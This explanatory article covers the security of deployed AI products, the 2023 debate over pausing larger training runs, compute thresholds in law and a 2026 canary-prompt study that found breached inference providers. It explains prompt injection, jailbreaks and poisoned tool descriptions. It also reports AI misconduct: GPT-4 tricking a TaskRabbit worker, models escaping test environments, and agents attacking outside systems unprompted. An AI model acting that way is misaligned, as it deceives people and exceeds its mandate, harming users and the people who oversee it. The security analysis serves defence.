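# Security risks of deployed AI products, and how they compare with the risks of training larger models

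## What a deployed AI product is made of and where it can fail

A deployed AI product is an AI model together with the software, servers, data and tools through which people use it. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and the assistants inside office programs. Most use a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text in reply, using a very large set of numbers fixed by training on text. People can misuse these products, outsiders can break into them, and the companies that run them can leak what customers typed. These risks have been part of a dispute over AI policy since 2023, when critics of a call to pause the training of larger models replied that existing products were already insecure and that a pause would not fix them.

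### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant when the company's contract with a supplier ends, and tells it to put the date in the calendar. The request's path through the product, described below, is a composite. A large vendor may run most of the steps itself, while a company that builds its own assistant may combine parts from several vendors.

The request starts from the employee's account. A credential is a password, key or token that gives whoever holds it access to a system. Here it is the employee's sign-in, often with a second factor such as a code on a phone. Microsoft stores each question and answer from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant of this type, in a chat history that the user can reread or delete. Anyone who takes over the account can also read that history.

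The application then looks for relevant material. Copilot searches only the mail, chats and documents that the signed-in employee already has permission to read. This is close to the rule of least privilege, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *least privilege*, defines as restricting users, and the processes that act for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. It is somewhat looser than that rule because an employee can usually open many files unrelated to the contract in question, and so can the assistant. If the company has shared its legal folder with all staff, the assistant will search it for any employee.

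Next, the application combines the retrieved passages with the employee's question and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and sends everything to the model as one text. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. A sentence in a document can therefore work as a command. Prompt injection means placing such a sentence in content that a model reads, so that the product acts for the attacker instead of the user. In the example, the supplier wrote part of the contract, so an outsider has contributed text to the prompt without accessing the company's systems.

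Applications often reach models through an AI gateway, a program that forwards requests to one or more companies that run models. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies install on their own servers, offers a single address for more than 100 such providers. The administrator gives each person, team or project a virtual key with its own budget and list of models, while the real provider keys stay in the gateway's database. Employees who leave therefore don't take provider keys with them, but the database holds the keys to many services in one place. LiteLLM encrypts those keys in storage, but it encrypts only specific sensitive data, not the whole database.

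The encryption protecting a request from the application usually ends at the gateway. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) notes that the gateway's operator can therefore see prompts, tool calls, credentials and responses. The operator also chooses which provider and model will answer, and writes the records that determine the bill. The operator may be the company's own technical staff or, if the company rents the gateway, another firm. A company that rents has little means of checking which model produced a normal-looking answer.

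How much text the gateway stores depends on its settings. According to LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB*, the software by default records even requests it rejects, such as those with an expired key. An administrator can also set it to store the prompts themselves. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* describes how the software then masks strings that look like known types of access token. A price or penalty clause from the contract doesn't follow a recognisable pattern like that, so it would presumably stay readable to anyone who can open the logs.

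The request now reaches the inference provider, the company that runs the model on its servers and returns the answer. The credential here is the provider key, and a stranger who obtains it can send requests at the customer's expense. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default, and for longer where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Some features store more data, such as saved conversations, which stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on requests sent through its programming interface unless the customer opted in.

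Some customers get zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store their requests and answers. OpenAI must approve each customer first, and several features may still store data. OpenAI also keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review it.

An employee may not know which company runs the model. In January 2026 Microsoft began offering models from Anthropic, another AI developer, in its office products under Microsoft's own contract terms. The models were on by default for most commercial customers, but off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. Copilot displays a notice when an Anthropic model is in use, but by then the administrator's choice or the default setting has already determined where the text may go.

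The remaining step is to add the calendar entry, which the model cannot do itself. It can only produce text that names a tool and fills in the details, here the date and a title. The application reads that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as further input. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes the design as a prompt, a set of tools and a loop that alternates between running the model and running a tool. A program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools is called an agent.

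*Securing the Agent* (2026) describes how developers began with services that returned text for a prompt, then added document retrieval and later tools, with each phase inheriting the security gaps of the one before. For example, if a document contains a planted instruction, an assistant that only retrieves documents may give a false answer, while one that can also send mail may carry the instruction out.

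The credentials at this step are the tokens the application uses to write to the calendar, send mail or query a database. Someone who can steer the model's output can use those permissions without ever seeing a token. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard under which a tool server gives the model each tool's name, description and input format. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model treats the description as trusted context, so whoever writes it can influence what the agent does. The tool server is also ordinary code, with the usual flaws. It receives whatever the agent sends, and its owner's retention rules apply to its copy of that data even when the inference provider has promised to store nothing.

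Finally, the answer goes back to the employee, with more logging on the way. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* lists logging as a separate step for Copilot Chat, a simpler product that cannot fetch company files by itself. The service stores the prompt and response in the customer's mail system, for audits and legal searches, before it returns the answer. Developers may also add monitoring software. An experimental version of *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, from the open monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, allows such software to capture prompts and answers but requires a way to turn this off, partly because users may enter sensitive information. A single contract clause can therefore end up in a chat history, an audit store, a gateway log, a provider's abuse log and a monitoring service, each with its own administrators and deletion date.

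### Four kinds of failure

Security specialists describe what can go wrong with a system in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means only people and programs with permission can read the data. Integrity means the data and the system's output stay correct, and nobody alters them without permission. Availability means people can use the system when they need it. These terms describe the damage but not its cause, which determines who could have prevented it.

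Misuse is deliberate harmful use of a product by someone who has access to it. The employee in the example might ask the assistant for a convincing letter, in the supplier's name, that directs payments to a new bank account. Every server works as designed, only authorized people hold credentials, and the victim may have no connection to the product. If the developer has tried to block such requests, the user may look for a wording that gets around the block, called a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a separate attacker's goal, alongside breaches of availability, integrity and privacy. The model is central to misuse because the misuser wants its abilities.

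In an attack on the product, an outsider turns the system against its owner or its users. The attack may go through the model, as when a hidden instruction in the contract leads the assistant to send out other documents. It may also bypass the model, as when the attacker steals a provider key from the gateway or exploits a programming error in a tool server. Any of these attacks could expose the contract to a stranger, but a model that never followed hidden instructions would prevent only the first.

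Carelessness can expose data without a break-in. An administrator might put the gateway's log database on the internet without a password, or a web server might send a configuration file full of provider keys to anyone who requests it. These mistakes don't involve the model, and they could expose a hotel's booking database in the same way. AI products differ mainly in what the data contains, since people type things into an assistant that they would not enter into a booking form, and in how many places may store a copy.

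An agent can also do harm without an attacker or any malicious intent. One told to tidy the contracts folder might mistake the signed versions for duplicates and delete them. The model's error causes the harm, but the permissions the company granted determine its extent. With read-only access, the agent could have made the same mistake without deleting anything. Whether such an event counts as a security failure depends partly on the definition. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary from their taxonomy, but *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) defines AI security issues as adversarial or accidental conditions that undermine confidentiality, integrity or availability. The wider definition seems more useful for comparing products, since the company loses its contracts whether or not there was an attacker.

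A single incident can combine these failures. A careless exposure of keys becomes an attack once a stranger uses them, and a person who misuses one product may do so to attack another. It still helps to identify which failure came first, because different people have to fix each one.

The weaknesses also lie in different parts of the system. Yang and colleagues, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, divide a deployed agent into four layers and give a typical weakness for each. In the infrastructure layer, a misconfigured model server is open to anyone. In the tool layer, a flaw in a tool server's code lets an outsider run commands. In the behaviour layer, someone can talk the agent into disclosing its system prompt. In the last layer, the model answers a disguised request for instructions on making weapons, and this is the only one of the four weaknesses that belongs to the model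 alone. Testers need different evidence for each. A scan can find the open server within moments, but testers need many attempts to estimate how often a model resists jailbreaks.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 753 posts about security problems from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. They counted 945 mentions of issues with systems and software, 339 with external tools and services, 164 with models and 77 with data. Models and data account for about 16 per cent of these mentions. The software count is somewhat inflated for this comparison because it includes 325 mentions of incompatible components that crash or destabilise a program. Excluding them raises the share for models and data to only about 20 per cent. The counts cover what developers of open projects discuss, and are a poor guide to how much harm each type of issue does. Misuse in particular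 would rarely appear in these posts, because people who misuse a product don't report it to the developers.

### Training a model and deploying it

Training is the process that produces the model. A developer first has the model learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and afterwards adjusts it with smaller sets of examples and human judgements, partly to curb harmful output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token, or word fragment, of training text:

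training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Several laws and proposals measure scale by the number of training operations because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

Deployment comes after training, and it is often done by someone other than the developer. The developer may publish the model for anyone to run or offer paid access to it, and other companies then build products on top. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. The training figure doesn't include these operations. The formula behind it also has no term for anything else along the path of the request, such as the gateway, the sharing settings of the legal folder or the password on the log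 database.

Training and deployment can therefore be regulated separately. A government could ban training runs above a certain size, and the contract assistant would keep working with the same model, keys and logs. Developers could still train a model ten times larger if the government instead required every operator to encrypt logs and limit what agents may do.

Training affects some of the security risks of a deployed product. Someone who plants false or malicious material in the training text can affect every product built on the model, and adjustments made late in training influence how readily the deployed model follows a harmful request. A more capable model may also be more useful to someone who misuses it and, as an agent, may do more good or harm with the permissions it has. A limit on training could therefore affect misuse and how agents behave to some degree, but it would have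 no evident effect on security failures such as a database without a password.

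## The 2023 call to pause training, and the reply that existing products were already insecure

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months.

### What the letter asked for

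In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter has since collected more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk. PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute then began to verify signatories.

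The institute's main reason was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, or develop minds that might eventually replace humanity, and it did not want unelected technology executives to decide. It also quoted OpenAI, which had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The institute said that point had arrived. Most of this is a capability-scale concern, a worry about the danger of training ever more capable models, whatever products companies build on them.

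During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside auditors were to check compliance. The institute also wanted researchers to focus on making the leading existing systems more accurate, safe, transparent and robust, among other qualities. It asked governments for new regulators, a system of audits and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media and trace leaked models.

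In ordinary technical usage, "robust" includes resistance to attack, so the letter covered the security of existing products in general terms. But it described no attack on a product, and its request to improve existing systems included no deadline or test.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied within days in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, safety and effects on work were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the institute had picked a speculative version of each and passed over the one already hurting people. On misinformation, they thought that propagandists find it harder to distribute false stories than to write them, and that careless use of AI was the larger problem. The news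 site CNET, for instance, had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.

On safety, they pointed to insecure products. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. By choosing their prompts cleverly, users have already extracted confidential details about nearly every chatbot that companies have released.
2. Developers are now connecting the models to real-world applications, which makes such weaknesses more damaging.
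3. Attackers could make a personal assistant reveal its user's data or take harmful actions, such as shutting down systems. They might even spread worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, through language models.
4. These attacks need no leap in capability, because existing models are vulnerable to them.
5. A pause on new development does nothing about harm from models already in use.
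6. Regulators should therefore rely on product safety and consumer protection, with different measures for, say, a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical tool.

The fifth step applies equally to security, although it comes from their passage on labour, where the harms were the unpaid use of artists' work and the low wages of people who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT.

The evidence for these steps was uneven in 2023. People had already extracted confidential details from chatbots, but the details were about the chatbots themselves, such as their hidden instructions, and the leaks did little damage. The hijacked assistants and worms were still predictions, because OpenAI was only then adding plugins that let ChatGPT use other services, and few assistants could read a person's mail or run commands. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the institute for speculating, but this part of their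 own case was also speculative, though it assumed much less change. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 now make it possible to test those predictions.

Their claim that no leap is necessary means only that existing models are capable enough for these attacks to work, so a pause that failed to remove the present risk might still keep it from growing.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against combining a pause with work to secure existing products. They thought that fears of science-fiction catastrophe had already diverted resources from pressing risks, and that a gesture like a pause made it easier to avoid difficult policy debates, such as whether to tax AI companies to fund the arts. They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the price was falling quickly, and many people knew how to make them. Developers had also learned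 to compress models. A 4-gigabyte version of Meta's LLaMA ran on a 2020 MacBook Air and was, by their account, in the same class as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. In their view, size was no longer the main source of new abilities, and both usefulness and risk would come mostly from the thousands of applications that developers were building with language models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that the letter's alarm would make existing weaknesses harder to fix. Fear of powerful models gives companies a reason to restrict access to them, and OpenAI had cited the danger of malicious propaganda as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4. Outside researchers find many security flaws, but they need access to do so. The argument is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a model on a laptop limits it. Researchers could examine that model without any company's permission,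 and attacks that worked on it might also teach them something about closed models. They could not use it to study a closed product as a whole, with its particular instructions, filters and connections, so the argument is strongest for closed products.

### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Its four listed authors objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought fearmongering and hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations, and they blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the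 far future of humanity.

They hardly mention security in their statement. The harms they listed were worker exploitation and the taking of data to build profitable products, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the information people rely on, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to require companies to disclose when media is synthetic, document their training data and model designs, and be accountable for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and migrants who face automated border surveillance, to have a say.

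Their point about language also matters for security. People who talk about a chatbot as a mind with intentions tend to trust its output too much and to blame the system for what its makers did. Gebru and colleagues held that the builders should be accountable. By that reasoning, when a product leaks its customers' conversations, attention should go to the company that chose to store them and decided who could read them.

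They exaggerated in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because the institute had asked for liability when AI causes harm and for the same watermarks that they endorsed. They had a stronger case that it gave these measures less priority than a hypothetical danger. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, also raised the practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

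### The institute's answers

The institute responded on 31 March 2023 with *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It conceded that the pause would not affect the use of systems already on the market, but denied that this showed indifference to their harms. It wrote that AI systems of any capability cause harm, including through discrimination, misinformation and weaponization, and that people can work on those harms and future ones together. As evidence, it cited its support for a US framework for managing AI risk, for action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI, and for the European Union's AI Act.

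This weakens the accusation that concern about future models crowds out everything else, at least for the institute itself. The accusation could still hold for legislators and journalists, who have limited time, and neither side offered data on where their attention went.

The institute answered the charge of hype by saying that leading scientists and companies thought AI could be built to compete with the best humans at almost any task, and that it knew of no natural barrier to this. It admitted that it might be wrong, but thought the consequences of being right were too large to ignore. For readers who were still unconvinced, it gave examples from existing systems. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons, and during OpenAI's tests GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots.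 These examples support the institute's view that models can be dangerous, but they also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that existing models already posed dangers.

The institute gave a more technical answer to Mitchell's objection. It said that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to all runs above some threshold. This approach has a practical advantage because only a handful of companies could train at that scale, whereas product safety rules would have to cover thousands of applications. The institute also argued that the companies might welcome a pause but feared losing ground to competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. It accepted that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months and hoped the pause would build political will for them. As a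 precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

Neither the letter nor the FAQ discusses stolen data or hijacked assistants. The closest thing to a reply is the institute's general position that safe products and caution about larger models are both necessary. The major developers did not pause training.

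### From a six-month pause to bans and pacing

Later proposals have moved away from a fixed pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially every mental task. The ban would have no time limit and would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, which does not mention training runs or existing products.

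US politicians took up the idea in two proposals, neither of which Congress has passed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and any with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. If the headline is right, the bill would apply to some products already in service, which the 2023 letter deliberately left alone. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, combines limits on development with rules for products. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, it would allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable when their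 models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

California's government is considering a similar combination. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing from training through deployment, and a power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The announcement followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

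Some of the pressure to slow down now comes from the developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He was concerned that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to, in an incident involving Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take control of computers across the whole internet. Under his plan, training would continue while independent evaluators start work inside each company, companies in democracies then adopt common limits, and governments worldwide finally coordinate.

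Amodei also thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra months. That is a reasonable objection if the purpose of a pause is to learn how capable models go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's list suggests another use for the time, since engineers can restrict what an assistant may read and send even if it is not yet capable of deception. The institute had itself asked for work on existing systems.

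*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably to the essay. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes harm more likely but questioned whether the industry should police itself, particularly under a plan from the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. The institute had made much the same complaint about unelected technology leaders in 2023.

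One detailed plan for slowing down would leave deployed products running and perhaps expand them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log everything they run on their chips and publish the share used for each activity. Companies would then slow down by moving chips away from research on new capabilities. In the paper's illustration, that research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. They concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but think additional audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Such a plan would directly address the concern about training larger, more capable models. Unless other rules came with it, it might also increase the security risks of deployed products, which could handle more requests and store more conversations.

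### Rules that depend on training compute

Some places have put a threshold into law, as the institute suggested, although they use it for a different purpose. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, to reduce serious risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

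California's threshold is ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the state law known as SB 53, explains that a "frontier model" is a broadly useful model whose developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. SB 53 mainly requires developers of such models to publish safety plans and report incidents.

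As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the European threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of text. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach the Californian threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

Both laws allow training runs of any size, but a run above the compute threshold gives the model's developer extra duties. Some of these concern security, so the threshold can also help protect products. However, a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model and leaves the logs unsecured gets no new duties from the amount of compute used to train that model. Many of the AI Act's other rules depend on what a system is for, which is closer to the product-by-product approach that Narayanan and Kapoor favoured.

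A numerical cutoff could miss dangerous models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation.

A December 2026 disclosure suggests that the problem now extends to the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic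 cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not count as frontier models under SB 53, though a company that has also trained a larger model may still have duties of its own. All of them could still exceed the European threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more compute. Other developers probably have such models too. Our World in Data, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the highest figure at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is more than nine times the Californian threshold. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong if they expected developers to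 lose interest in scale. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above or below a threshold.

Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss. This measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A developer that reached a limit would wait until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected that loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137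 to o3's 149. Test conditions varied, so small differences in score may mean little, but the twelve-point gap between the two OpenAI models is harder to dismiss.

A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may bring its own safety problems. He would test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. He would also give independent evaluators access to each company's internal processes.

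The Claude figures are awkward for anyone who hopes to enforce a slowdown by monitoring large computing centres. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposed agreement under which developers could safely publish their improved algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If training a leading model takes fewer operations than the planners assumed, a smaller cluster that nobody monitors may be enough.

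## Two million planted secrets: where prompts go after they are sent

Narayanan and Kapoor expected attackers to get at people's data by giving a model cleverly worded instructions. A 2026 experiment looked for a simpler kind of theft, in which someone copies a prompt on its way to the model or after it arrives. The experiment was led by HD Moore, creator of the security-testing tool Metasploit and chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos. Between July and November, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets to widely used AI services and waited to see whether anyone used the secrets. Moore reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (19 November 2026) that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen, and zero data retention settings had been ignored.

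### How the canaries worked

A canary is a unique fake secret planted so that any use of it shows someone has read it. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists the types Moore used: an access key for Amazon's cloud service AWS, a password for a remote server, a web link, and a reference to a private code repository. The team put each secret in one prompt, sent it once to one provider, and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use the secret.

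The AWS keys opened real but empty accounts that recorded all activity. If someone tried a key, the log would show which key, the time and the network address. The team could then look up the one prompt that had contained that key, along with the model, gateway and privacy setting used. The keys are too long to guess. A leak from Dragos's own records could in principle produce the same signal, but the stolen keys would then probably be ones sent to many providers, not just to one provider during a few short periods.

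Software often opens links automatically, for example to check them for malware, so a visit to a planted link shows that a system processed the prompt but not that a person read it. A login with a planted password is stronger evidence of misuse, because nobody has an innocent reason to use a password found in a stranger's prompt. Canaries don't detect anyone who reads a prompt and does nothing with it, or who takes only the business information and ignores the keys, so an untouched canary doesn't prove that a prompt stayed private.

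### Tracing two thousand routes

When a customer sends a prompt to one company, several others may handle it. The AI gateway OpenRouter, for example, forwards each request to one of many inference providers, which may forward it again. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that every company along the way can see the whole prompt and answer. The use of a canary therefore shows which route a prompt leaked on, but not always which company was responsible.

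To narrow this down, the team built what Moore called "something like traceroute for AI inference", referring to a standard tool that lists the machines between two computers. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes two techniques. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly malformed requests. When a provider rejects one, it returns an error message, and each gateway on the way back wraps that message in one of its own. The layers show which companies handled the request.

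The team traced about two thousand routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. An unidentified system may be harmless, such as a server the provider rents, but customers can't check the privacy terms of a company they don't know is involved. One seller also added about 1,000 hidden tokens (roughly 750 English words) to every prompt, which can change the model's answer.

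### Intruders at three providers

The most serious finding was that attackers had stolen data from inside three inference providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them.

The largest theft involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. The team had sent each key in a single request to the same provider, during a few short windows in late October, and the intruder took every request sent in those windows. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and further secrets, and tried to add new users to keep access. The thief also tried to create keys for the AI models that Amazon hosts, and in all sent tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems.

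Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. An intruder watching only the model's server would not have seen those requests, so Dragos concluded that this intruder was copying traffic where it first arrived. KBY Technologies rightly treats this as an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. Gateways such as LiteLLM also log rejected requests, so the intruder might instead have read a log, if it included the prompts. But the intruder took everything sent in certain short windows, which seems to fit live copying better.

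One attacker appears to have broken into two of the three providers, because someone used secrets from both together, almost immediately, from one rented server. On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, a tool that uses a language model to search for ways into computer systems, but only to confirm that keys it already had still worked. The attacker therefore made little use of AI, at least in the activity Dragos could see.

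The planted keys led to empty accounts, so their theft harmed nobody. But the providers handled the bait alongside ordinary traffic, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives an example of what such requests can contain. It describes a breach that came to light the same month, the second security incident at the inference provider Fireworks AI, which exposed customer data and some conversations with Notion AI, the assistant in a notes and documents program. Many of the people in those conversations had probably never heard of Fireworks.

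### What a retention setting can and cannot do

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had zero data retention switched on. The provider may have kept its promise all the same, because the promise concerns storage after the provider has processed a request. The usual order of events is as follows:

1. The request reaches the provider's outermost server, which removes the encryption that protected it in transit.
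2. Software checks the customer's key and the format of the request, and rejects it if something is wrong.
3. The model processes the text and produces an answer.
4. The provider sends the answer back.
5. The provider stores or discards the prompt, depending on the customer's setting.

As Moore put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An intruder who copies the request at the first step has it before the setting takes effect, and keeps that copy even if the provider deletes its own.

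An intruder who reaches the server running a model could also read prompts, because the model needs readable text to work on. NEAR AI (2026), another inference provider, reported that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models, to take control of one server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched users' requests while the server was processing them. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents. Stricter deletion could have reduced the loss of these stored records, but it would not have protected the requests that the server was processing.

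NEAR AI also said that the intruder could have watched some requests sent in its confidential mode. This mode uses private inference, a group of techniques that several companies offer as stronger protection than a promise of privacy. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a machine with special hardware, where only the program inside can read it. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the program, so a customer can check the program before sending anything. This should prevent someone who copies traffic at the provider's outermost server from reading prompts. But the certificate only shows which program is running. If that program has a flaw like the one in SGLang, an intruder may still be able to read prompts.

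Retention settings do help against theft from storage. In November, the provider Together AI disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that some of the prompts customers had sent in June and July had been stolen. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of requests to three models for software testing, mostly on four days between 24 June and 14 July, and kept them in a private online repository. An AI coding agent then published code containing a credential for that repository. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, and TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider then tested secrets found in them.

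The leak happened without anyone attacking the model or steering the agent. The agent made a mistake that human programmers also make, and the company had kept prompts that it could have deleted after the tests. A routine scan for credentials before publication or a credential that expired after a few days might have stopped the leak. Five of the secrets in the stolen samples were decoys planted by security researchers, so Together may be one of Dragos's three breached providers, though Dragos has not named them.

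### Sellers who kept the prompts

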